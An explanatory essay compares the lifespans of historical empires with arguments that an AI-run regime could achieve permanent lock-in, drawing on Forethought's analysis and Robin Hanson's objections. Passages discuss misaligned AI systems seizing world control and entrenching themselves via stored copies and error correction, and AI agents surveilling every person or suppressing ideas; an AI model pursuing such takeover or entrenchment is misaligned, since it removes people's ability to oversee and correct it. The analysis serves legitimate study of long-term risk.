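# Why long-lived empires fractured and whether an AI regime would escape those causes

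## How long empires have lasted and what ended them

An empire is a large state in which one government rules over several territories. Empires have existed for about five thousand years, and none of the ancient ones survives. Some lasted a single reign, and a few lasted more than a thousand years. Historians attribute their endings to fights over the succession, breakaway provinces, mutinous armies, empty treasuries and foreign invasion, usually several at once. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently asked whether a government run by AI systems, which need not die and which their operators can copy, would escape these causes. The research organisation Forethought thinks it largely could. Its *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) holds that an institution built on AI could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years.

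### Terms

The political scientist Rein Taagepera defined an empire in *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) as "any relatively large sovereign political entity whose components are not sovereign", whatever the state called itself. Stefano Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) adds that one part, the metropolis, must rule the others, which excludes federations of equals.

An empire breaks up when its own parts become separate states, as the fifteen Soviet republics did in 1991. In a conquest, an outside power takes the territory, as Persia took Egypt in 525 BC. In a change of dynasty, new rulers take over a state that otherwise continues. In a slow decline, the state loses land or power piece by piece, as the Ottoman Empire did in the Balkans for most of the nineteenth century. Historians may struggle to name the year in which a state that declined this way ended.

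An AI regime is a government in which AI systems do the essential work of force, administration, surveillance and production, whether a human or an AI is in charge. It might rule only one country among many. A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which humans could in principle run without AI. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely, for instance because one set of values keeps power. It can happen without a durable government, since Forethought also counts human extinction as lock-in. Forethought's claim about millions of years concerns a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power and any number of stably loyal AI agents.

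Much of the argument depends on the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a delegate to serve the person who delegates when the two have different aims and information. Suppose a king sends a collector to a distant province to gather the grain tax. The collector takes in 100 cartloads, reports a poor harvest, sends 60 to the capital and keeps 40. The king, who did not see the harvest, can send an inspector, but the collector can offer the inspector 10 of the 40 cartloads. The king can replace the collector every two years to stop any one man from building a following, but then no collector ever knows the province well. If the king does nothing, the collector may in time spend the grain on soldiers and become a rival.

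By Taagepera's measurements, the largest empires grew from 1.3 to about 5 million square kilometres between roughly 700 and 500 BC, which he attributed to improved ways of delegating power. But every ruler still depended on people with purposes of their own. Forethought argues that an institution could survive without this dependence by handing all the tasks it needs for survival to artificial minds that share its aims.

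### The causes

Accounts of how empires ended return to seven causes.

- When a ruler dies without an agreed heir, rivals may divide the state, as Alexander the Great's generals did after his death in 323 BC.
- Governors far from the capital can keep their province's taxes and troops and stop obeying; southern Egypt became independent in this way around 2300 BC, by Taagepera's dating, as the Old Kingdom weakened.
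- Soldiers can turn on the ruler they protect, as the Praetorian Guard did when it killed the Roman emperor Pertinax in AD 193.
- A ruling group can lose its solidarity and split into factions, and in the Caliphate of Córdoba a civil war among such factions, which began in 1009, left some dozens of small kingdoms.
- The cost of holding territory can outgrow the revenue from it: after the Vandals took Carthage in 439, the western Roman government could no longer pay for the armies it needed.
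- Subordinates can send false reports that hide a state's weakness from its rulers, as officials in Soviet Uzbekistan did when they reported cotton that nobody had grown.
- Foreign enemies can destroy a state outright, and the Medes and Babylonians did this to Assyria by 608 BC.

Several of these causes can be present without ending the state. The Roman Empire survived most of its rulers' violent deaths. *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, a statistical study of the emperors' reigns, cites a count in which 43 of 69 rulers died violently, including by suicide and in battle against foreigners.

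### Counting lifespans

Measuring how long empires lasted requires a rule for when each began and ended. Taagepera measured areas on the maps in historical atlases and plotted each empire's size against time. He then found its stable maximum size, the level above which only 5% of the area under the curve lies, so that a brief conquest hardly affects the result. He measured duration from when the empire first reached 80% of that size to when it later fell to 50%. Egypt's New Kingdom had a stable maximum of 0.85 million square kilometres. It reached 80% of this around 1500 BC and fell to half around 1000 BC, so its duration was 500 years.

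Under a second rule, Taagepera counted successive empires in the same heartland as distinct only if the gap between them lasted more than 30% of the first one's duration, a threshold he admitted was rather arbitrary. He also warned that durations depend "in a crucial way" on such questions of identity. For example, foreign rulers called the Hyksos held Egypt between the Middle and the New Kingdom. If historians regard the Hyksos as quickly assimilated, the two kingdoms might count as a single empire of record length.

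Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), which used data up to the 1990s, found that large states spent a median of 130 years above half their peak size. It found no change in that figure over five millennia. Only about twenty-five of these states had lasted more than two centuries.

Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, analyzed Taagepera's figures for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that an empire's chance of ending did not depend on its age. The mean life was about 220 years, so the hazard rate (the chance that a surviving empire would end in a given year) was about 1/220, or 0.45%, whether the empire was twenty years old or two hundred. Lifetimes with a constant hazard rate follow an exponential distribution, so the share of empires still standing after t years is e^(−t/220).

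Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints data on 41 empires, and their durations fit an exponential curve well. Fourteen lasted less than a century and four lasted five centuries or more, compared with the curve's predictions of about fifteen and four. The mean duration is less certain than the fit, partly because of Elam, in what is now Iran. Taagepera put a question mark beside its duration of 1,000 years because its breakdowns may have left no record. Without Elam, the mean falls from 215 years to 196.

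Ciliberti repeated the exercise with 168 empires and a different source of dates. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 that an exponential distribution with that mean implies. A standard statistical test did not reject the exponential. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on extraterrestrial life, fits an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years to past human civilisations, using a sample it describes as unrepresentative.

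A larger study contradicts the constant hazard. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states. They found that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. According to the summary in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the pattern appeared both in 324 states from a new database called MOROS and in 291 polities from Seshat, a historical databank. *The vulnerability of aging states* says that a few states have persisted for millennia because their risk stops rising, whereas the human risk of death keeps rising with age. The economist Robin Hanson cites the result in Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* to support his view that governments decay.

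Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons for the rise. Testing any of these explanations would require evidence beyond lifespans.

If states do weaken with age, they might be expected to shrink before they end. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of fourteen empires and interprets the limits on their size as accumulating burdens of administration, finance and supply. Four of the fourteen are wartime empires, including Nazi Germany, and their collapse in battle is poor evidence about ageing. In Ciliberti's much larger sample, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to full size and stayed there until they ended, and only the longer-lived ones contracted noticeably first. For many empires, then, neither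 age nor loss of territory was a reliable sign that the end was near.

### Why the hazard findings differ

The disagreement is partly due to the small sample. Forty-one lifetimes are too few to tell whether an empire's risk of ending stays constant as it ages or starts low and rises for a while. Arbesman himself acknowledged that more complex equations would describe the data more precisely, according to Discover Magazine.

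The studies also measure an empire's age from different points. Scheffer and colleagues count from the formation of a state, while Taagepera counts from the date at which an empire has nearly reached full size, so every empire on his list had already survived its early growth. If the low-risk years fall mostly in that period, his figures would cover only the later years, when the risk is constant. This difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Ciliberti counts from founding dates and still finds an exponential distribution. But his test is weak. He estimated the mean from the same data he tested, which makes the fit look better than it is, and he did not try a curve with a rising hazard.

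The definition of an ending matters at least as much. Luke Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes his start and end dates as rough markers of "significant changes to state form, function, and/or sovereignty". Under that rule, Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, and so can a change of dynasty in China. Taagepera looked only at territory, and his data give Parthia, in Iran, 700 years from about 60 BC, or until about AD 640. That span must include the Sasanian dynasty, which overthrew the Parthian kings in AD 224, so Kemp's rule would probably count it as two states. Joining dynasties together produces a few very long-lived empires, which is consistent with an exponential curve. Separating them removes those long lives and clusters the endings around the age when dynasties tend to fall, so the hazard appears to rise with age.

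MOROS's entry rules may also lower the measured early risk. Kemp includes only states whose institutions could work without a ruler's charisma. This excludes kingdoms that fell apart with their founder, whose early endings would raise the hazard among young states. He also left out 30 polities, including Elam and Venice, because their dates or statehood were unclear. Scheffer and colleagues allowed for doubtful dates by using a range of estimates (Constantinople fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453), but this doesn't correct for states missing from the database.

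These curves also may not show how a single state's risk of ending changes as it ages. Fragile states end first and sturdy ones remain, so the average risk among the survivors can hold steady or fall even while each state grows weaker.

On balance, the rise over two centuries has better support because it is based on many more cases. The agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it seems, since Kemp compiled MOROS partly from Seshat. None of these counts measures breakup alone. Kemp marked the Chinese dynastic changes in his data, but when he described the dataset in 2024 he had not finished coding every ending by type. The project's page at CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, lists the planned types as collapse, transformation, conquest and dynastic shift. The mean life of 220 years is therefore calculated from endings of every kind, so the hazard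 of breakup alone must be lower than that mean implies.

### The arithmetic of competing causes

The dispute about the first two centuries matters little over very long spans, because a state that lasts for thousands of years spends nearly all of them on the flat part of the hazard curve. A rough calculation can therefore assume a constant hazard. With a mean life of 220 years, about 1% of states would reach 1,000 years (e^(−1000/220)).

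If several causes act independently, their hazards add up, so h = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, and the mean life is 1/h. Removing a cause subtracts its term from the sum. If the seven causes listed above were equally dangerous, a regime immune to six of them would last 1,540 years on average. The table shows the effect of removing larger shares of the hazard.

| Share of hazard removed | Mean life (years) | Chance of reaching 1,000 years | Chance of reaching 10,000 years |
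|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 1% | effectively zero |
| 80% | 1,100 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 2,200 | 63% | 1% |
| 99% | 22,000 | 96% | 63% |
| 99.978% | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

A regime that escaped four-fifths of the historical hazard would be remarkably durable by human standards, but it would still almost certainly be gone within 10,000 years. For regimes to last a million years on average, the hazard would have to be about 4,500 times smaller than the historical one, and even then only 37% of them would reach their millionth year. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the hazard would have to be about 43,000 times smaller.

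The result changes if the remaining hazard falls as the regime ages. If a state started at the historical rate of 1/220 a year and its hazard halved every century, its total hazard over all time would be about 0.66, and its chance of never ending would be e^(−0.66), or 52%. No dataset described above shows human states becoming steadily safer like this. Anyone arguing that an AI regime would be permanent has to show either that its hazard would start extraordinarily small or that it would keep falling.

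The assumption that the causes are independent is also doubtful. An empty treasury leads to unpaid soldiers, and unpaid soldiers to mutiny, so refilling the treasury may prevent the other problems. But Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author of the Scheffer study, said in a Washington State University release that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they take effect. If he is right, a weak state that escapes one trigger remains exposed to the next, so removing a trigger adds less to its life than the formula predicts.

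*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of Old World history. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, as population growth left too few elite positions to go round, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If the rate of internal collapse stayed the same, ending annexation would raise the average lifespan from 220 years to about 730. But the largest simulated empires, which had few rivals able to invade them, did not last correspondingly long, and all of them collapsed from within. Because the model has this collapse mechanism built in, it cannot show that real empires behave this way, but it shows how one cause of an empire's end can replace another that becomes less likely.

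An AI regime could also face new causes of collapse, each adding to the total yearly risk. If a fault in the AI systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bringing the regime down, its mean lifespan would be about 1,000 years even if every historical cause were gone.

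## The case that AI removes the causes of breakup

For a regime to last a million years, AI would have to cut the historical hazard several thousandfold and add almost no dangers of its own. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that this is possible. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. People could then record complicated goals in full detail and build institutions that pursue them faithfully. If most of the world's military and economic powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill recaps the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and explains how a government might become that durable in stages.

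### Caplan on totalitarian states

Part of the argument predates the current interest in AI. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian states could last. In extracts posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he observed that the main ones had been short-lived. Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Totalitarian states are no great long-term danger if they are short-lived by nature, but later dictators could learn from these regimes' mistakes if they were merely unlucky.

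Caplan thought succession was the weak point of totalitarian states. Such a state has to raise new leaders who still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must also expose those future leaders to outside influences or it will fall behind. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

He explains the Soviet collapse in a similar way. On Econlib (2009) he wrote that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have preserved communism forever, and on Econlib (2010) he blamed its fall on a generation of leaders too mild to kill for it. This is a conjecture about one case, since no evidence can show how a second Stalin would have fared in the 1980s. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman nevertheless cite Caplan on two of their four sources of past instability. Their claim is broader than his,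 because they think the same methods could preserve a liberal democracy or a religion as well as a tyranny.

### Four sources of instability and their remedies

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention first. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a state without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but after an American fleet arrived in 1853, the Japanese government rearmed, presumably out of fear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a world government would have no outsiders to fear. They claim only that such a government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. An AI regime that ruled a single country would still be exposed to foreign intervention.

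Ageing and death can destabilise a regime because a new leader may want different things from the old one. Democracies change too, as one generation of voters replaces another. AI systems do not age, and with copies in many places they would survive accidents and assassins. The three writers say they do not know how much instability ageing and death have caused.

New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop changing values in this way at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. Finnveden and his colleagues think this effect could stop mattering long before then, since no invention is likely to let a powerless faction overtake a coalition that already dominates the world and can make as many loyal agents as it likes.

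Internal rebellion takes two forms. In the first, the army or the security forces overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. AI systems that share the regime's goals would do neither. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters resist them. The regime could prevent this with a very large advantage in force. MacAskill also suggests that if most citizens are AI systems designed by the government, it could design them to approve of it and would then not need to watch them.

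These four headings cover most of the seven causes of imperial collapse described earlier. Mutinous guards, breakaway governors and divided elites all count as internal rebellion. Fiscal strain and false reports have no heading of their own, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not present their list as exhaustive. They discuss the cost of surveillance and administration, but not whether a regime's commitments might outgrow its revenue, as Rome's did.

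Most of the remedies also depend on one another. World government removes foreign rivals, but it needs loyal agents to hold it together, and a regime's dominance protects it against new technology only while its agents stay loyal. If loyalty failed, several causes of breakup could return at once.

### Preserving the goals

Laws and scriptures preserve the wishes of the dead poorly. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they think of a technology they never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing goals in minds instead. The mind could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working computer copy of a particular person's brain, or an AI system that has spent a long time discussing with the founders how their principles apply to hard cases. When a new dilemma came up, officials would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, tell it the facts and ask for a ruling.

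MacAskill gives the example of a dominant power that wants to fix its constitution for good. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then either puts that AGI in charge or builds every military and police system to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in several places, and it reloads the original to check that the working systems have kept to their goals. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of asking the Supreme Court.

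A stored mind is a very large file, and files decay. Digital error correction stores extra information that a computer can use to repair the damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than ordinary hardware, and a program compares the copies once a year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit is then about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 3 million with seven.

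If each of n copies has a chance p (below one half) of being wrong, the chance that a majority are wrong is at most (4p(1 − p))^(n/2), which falls exponentially as n grows. Even at the 1% error rate, 31 copies would give a 125-terabyte file a better than 99% chance of lasting a million years without a wrong bit.

More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Computation needs protection as well, because an error early in a long calculation can spoil everything after it. A regime could break the calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A task of w operations would then take on the order of w log w operations, which is feasible even for enormous tasks. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim that error correction could preserve values indefinitely and notes that nobody has worked on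 it explicitly since *AGI and Lock-in*.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. A fire or an earthquake can damage every bit in a building at once, so the copies have to be far apart, and the regime has to replace each lost copy before it loses the others. Distance does not help if a flaw in the repair program changes all the copies in the same way, because the majority vote would then preserve the error.

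Finnveden and his colleagues argue that if an AI regime had enough distant sites, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy everything it needs. For natural catastrophes, they cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters, so an AI regime would have to be considerably hardier to last that long. They think it would be, since pandemics do not infect machines, and asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust and killing plants. A regime with nuclear power or several years' stored fuel could keep running until the air cleared. That is plausible for the stored minds but less certain for the mines, power stations and chip factories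 that keep them running, because building a spare factory costs far more than copying a file.

### Loyal agents in every essential role

Preserving a regime's goals perfectly does not help if its agents ignore them, so the argument also depends on the AI systems being aligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define an aligned system as one that pursues the institution's goal at least as well as a very capable and highly motivated human would. Under their definition, the system can make mistakes but never sets out to bring the institution down.

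If such systems ran the army, the power supply, the factories and the administration, no human could seriously harm the regime merely by refusing to cooperate. Strikes and tax refusals would lose most of their force, and a general could not threaten to keep his troops in barracks. Opponents would have to attack, and the regime could watch for attacks. Finnveden and his colleagues think the regime would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons and from leaving for parts of space beyond its control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if exposure to them could make its AI systems disloyal.

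At the extreme, the regime could assign one AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and his colleagues note that renting eight A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, round-the-clock surveillance would cost about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, roughly seven times the output of the world economy at the time. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7% of that output. They cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so cost alone is a weak objection.

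They call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about military threats to the regime. In a world with one centre of power, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would escape. This new danger could end a regime even if every historical cause of breakup were gone.

All of this depends on whether developers can produce aligned systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody yet knows how, but they argue that a regime seeking lock-in would face an easier version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so the regime wouldn't have to control a superintelligence. The systems' values would only have to be close to the founders'. And a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, so it could use slow and expensive methods, such as repeatedly inspecting, testing and resetting its AI systems.

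Only a dominant government has this last advantage. A government in an arms race can't spend ten years studying each new system while its rivals deploy theirs. It might therefore have to win dominance with AI systems it had not properly checked, and then rely on them to check their successors.

Alignment might also weaken over time. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a system that learns from experience is supposed to change as it runs, and its goals may change along with its knowledge. A very cautious regime could forbid its AI systems to consider troubling arguments, or halt philosophical and technological progress altogether. But if it halted technology before learning how to leave the Earth, it would be unable to escape when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

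### Feasible or likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident in some steps than others. They say their arguments about storing goals and defending a dominant institution "seem solid". They are somewhat less certain that developers can align AI systems and that the systems will stay aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

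These judgements concern what is feasible, and the three writers say little about what is likely. A permanent regime could be technically possible and still never exist, because nobody wanted one or its opponents stopped it. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by a career-advice organisation, puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime over roughly the next century below 1%. It assumes that a dictator who had the technology and tried to entrench himself would succeed only 5% of the time. It also cites Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Both overall estimates are guesses, and 80,000 Hours describes its calculation as highly simplified.

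The agreement among these writers adds little independent support. 80,000 Hours calls *AGI and Lock-in* the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could use AI to entrench long-term control, and MacAskill relies on the same document for his account of AI-based institutions.

MacAskill makes the stronger claim that events within present lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. But he is mainly interested in whether values persist, which he considers much more important than whether a particular regime does. He suggests that if the United States were the first to build superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then upheld liberal ideas, the American founders might turn out to have influenced the very distant future. Values can outlive the state that promoted them, as Christianity outlived the Roman Empire.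 MacAskill could therefore be right about values even if AI regimes break up as often as empires did.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. If they can always secure the next period before the current one ends, they stay in power indefinitely. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had already suggested that a regime could spread the work of securing its stability over time in this way, first ensuring a few decades and later a few centuries.

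MacAskill doesn't give a probability for "very likely". If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, n periods last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years in total. Seven periods last 1,270 years and twenty last about 10 million. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

| Risk of failure in each period | Survival after 7 periods (1,270 years) | Survival after 20 periods (10 million years) | Survival in the long run |
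|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 48% | 12% | 0% |
| 1% every time | 93% | 82% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) | 77% | 69% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Even a steady 10% risk per period would be extraordinary by historical standards. At the historical hazard of 1/220 a year, only about 0.3% of states would last 1,270 years. Because each period is twice as long as the one before, a constant risk per period means the yearly risk halves each period. By the twentieth period, which lasts more than five million years, the yearly risk would have fallen from about 1% to about 1 in 50 million.

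Yet a regime with a steady risk of 10%, or even 1%, would still end eventually. To have any chance of lasting forever, a regime needs its risk per period to keep falling, and fast enough that the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. A 10% risk that halves each period meets this condition, since 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on comes to 20%. Dividing 10% by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on) gives an infinite total, so those regimes would all end eventually, though so slowly that 69% would survive 10 million years.

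The rulers would also struggle to know whether they were on course. If a regime has lasted T years without failing, a standard statistical rule of thumb implies only that its yearly risk of failure is probably below about 3/T. Each new period is longer than the regime's whole past, so a yearly risk of 3/T would mean at least a 95% chance of failure in the next period. A clean record could therefore never justify much confidence about the period ahead. The rulers would have to rely on tests of the AI systems themselves, which they could run often enough to catch small failures.

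### If alignment fails

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that people can solve alignment given enough time and effort. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world if developers deploy AGI widely before solving alignment. They do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after such a takeover.

The case therefore covers AI regimes whose founders chose the goals and made the agents loyal to them. A misaligned AI that seized power could still use error correction and store copies of its goals in distant places, but it would need loyal agents as much as any human ruler does. Unless it could rely on copies of itself, it would have to solve the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve.

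## The case that large regimes decay whatever they are made of

Even with loyal agents and well-preserved goals, a regime would not be permanent if large organisations wear out for other reasons, as Robin Hanson thinks they do. William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that immortal AGI systems could in principle keep a ruling ideology in place for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that immortality does not produce stable values or control of the world. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change. Hanson, who worked as a software engineer for nine years, says that software is also immortal, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". Immortal beings also do not necessarily dominate others. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal,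 and bacteria compete all the time.

### How a system rots

Hanson uses "rot" to mean that a system becomes harder to change usefully. He explained the process to the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Rot*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Engineers try to build large systems from separate parts so that they can change one part without touching the others. But new machines and new customers usually require matching changes in several parts at once. After that, anyone who changes one of those parts has to change the others too.

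Rules can come to depend on each other, which makes them harder to change. Suppose a government sets its officials' salaries under one rule and their travel allowances under another. When prices rise in the provinces, it ties the allowance to the salary grade. Anyone who later wants to reform the grades must also rewrite the travel rules. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might become linked this way, and a system with 100 parts has 4,950.

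Each patch takes less work than a redesign, so people keep patching until even small changes take a lot of work. Programmers can "refactor" a program, simplifying its structure while keeping most of the code, but Hanson says this works less well each time, and eventually they replace the program with a new one. Error correction doesn't prevent this kind of rot, which can happen without the file losing a single bit.

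Hanson sees the same pattern in firms, empires and legal systems, though reformers occasionally simplify the law, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Life on Earth and industries with many competing firms seem to escape it, because new organisms and new firms replace the old ones. He asks on Overcoming Bias whether global government would be more like such an industry or more like a single ageing firm, but does not answer.

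A commenter on Overcoming Bias who works with yeast explained why replacing an old system works better than repairing it. If each repair has a chance P of failing, the system's chance of surviving n repairs is (1 − P)ⁿ. When P is 1%, the system has a 37% chance of surviving 100 repairs and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. A lineage that reproduces needs only one success among many offspring. An AI regime could copy its systems freely, but identical copies would share the same weaknesses. To renew itself as a species does, it would have to let the copies vary and discard the worse ones, but their goals might then vary too.

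### Evidence from software

On software, Hanson cites only an article on technical debt (the extra work that hasty changes create later) and a study of decay in several evolving programs. Case studies can show that some programs decay, but not that nearly all large ones do. Otherwise he relies on engineers' experience. When Callard asked why programmers don't make changes that avoid new dependencies, Hanson said he had no good answer, but that the pattern was clear to anyone who had written a lot of software.

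The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015). He blames neglect, arguing that software becomes outdated when nobody maintains it as the machines around it change. His counterexamples include the web server Apache and Linux, which began as a system for 386 PCs and now runs much of the internet. Programmers have updated both heavily, and Lemire thinks modern Linux is thousands of times more flexible than the original.

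In *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture from its content, which people can change without disturbing the rest. He thinks programs like Linux have lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, since anyone can say after the fact that a long-lived program had a suitable architecture. It also suggests that an AI regime might last by keeping a small core fixed and confining change to everything else. That would work only if the problem of governing stayed similar enough for the core to still suit it.

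Neural networks may also behave differently from hand-written code. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that half-altered code usually breaks, whereas a network can keep working while it learns a new task in small steps, and can reuse what it already knows. Hanson replied that networks had not yet dealt with systems as complex as the ones he had in mind. Neither could point to a network that people had kept adapting for decades. In the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Hanson still maintained that large codebases inevitably rot.

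### Evidence from firms

The statistics on firms are better. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in any given year was roughly the same whatever its age, and about half were gone within a decade. That implies an annual risk of about 7%, some fifteen times what Arbesman found for ancient empires.

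Hanson cites this result himself but says firms still rot, because older ones grow more slowly. Yet in an Overcoming Bias essay on decay, he wrote that decay makes the chance of death rise with age in most complex systems, and that systems which don't decay can still die. By that standard, either these companies do not decay or their decay does not kill them.

Slower growth is also weak evidence of decay, since a firm that has already won most of its market has less room to grow. The source Hanson cites for slower growth is partly evidence against decay. *Firm Age, Productivity, and Intangible Capital* (Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi, 2020) found that the physical productivity of Japanese firms rises with age and explains most of their growth. It attributes the rise to the accumulation of intangible capital, above all organisational capital, which is roughly a firm's know-how and ways of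 working. Hanson thinks accumulated procedures make a firm rigid. Both views may be right, because a firm can get better at its existing business while getting worse at switching to another.

Individual firms might still become more likely to fail as they age, because the early loss of frail firms can hide this trend in the average, as it can with states. Companies listed on a stock exchange have also already survived their first years. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) extrapolates to a maximum company lifetime of 283 years if there were no takeovers or mergers. There would be no maximum if the risk of failure stayed constant with age, but the 283-year figure lies beyond the range of the data.

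How long an AI regime lasts depends heavily on whether its risk of collapse rises with age. Suppose a regime had removed the usual causes of collapse so thoroughly that its risk was one in a million a year. If the risk stayed constant, half of such regimes would last more than about 690,000 years. If decay doubled the risk every century, half would be gone after about 1,220 years. The data on firms suggest that large organisations still die, but not that they grow more fragile with age. The data on states fit Hanson's view better, because their risk rises for about two centuries, although that rise eventually stops.

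### Whether a restored original could govern

One reply to Hanson is that an AI regime could undo a change in its values. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if the goals of AGI systems drift, it may be possible to reset them to an earlier state. But the world would have changed in the meantime, and the restored system might not work well in it, just as an old program often fails on a new operating system even when every bit is intact.

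A mind has an advantage over an old program because it can learn. If systems decay because they lose flexibility as they adapt, restoring an early version would bring the flexibility back. Yeast researchers do something similar when they return to a frozen stock, usually after the 50 to 100 doublings for which the cells stay stable. But the thawed cells presumably go back into the same conditions as before.

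A mind restored after 300 years to check whether the current officials had drifted would first have to learn the law, technology and politics it had missed. If those officials chose what it read, they could steer its rulings. If it studied the world for itself, its goals might shift as it learned. The rulers could start several copies, give them different records and compare their conclusions, which would expose a slanted briefing. But if all the copies reached the same surprising conclusion, the rulers would still have to decide whether the old goals had drifted or whether new circumstances had changed what those goals required.

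Restoring a mind would also leave the surrounding laws, factories and software as they were, adapted to its recent versions. Hanson's own solution, in his first book, was to replace old minds. He imagined an economy run by emulations of human brains, and guessed that each would become fragile after a few centuries of its own experience. Copies of fresh scans of young humans would then take over. They would be more flexible, but they might not share the old values. An AI regime that trained new systems instead of restoring old ones would face the same risk.

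### Accepting stagnation

A regime might avoid rot by preventing change. Hanson told Callard that software for handling matrices has not rotted, because mathematicians have no reason to change what a matrix is. He also imagined a world government that saw its agencies decaying as they adapted, and so banned further change. Callard did not see why that should be frightening. She said that if everyone agreed to stop changing things, people could keep all their institutions.

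Hanson objected that outsiders who keep innovating eventually overwhelm a society that stagnates. But if one power ruled the whole Earth, the outsiders would be aliens, whom Hanson expects us to meet in roughly a billion years. On that timetable, a stagnant regime could still last for the millions of years that Forethought has in mind.

A regime may not be able to keep its circumstances constant, because no government can stop the climate from changing, easily mined ore from running out or crop diseases from evolving. It could keep enough technology and spare capacity to cope with such changes, but then it would be adapting again, and each adaptation could make its parts more dependent on one another. Stagnation would probably slow decay a great deal but not stop it.

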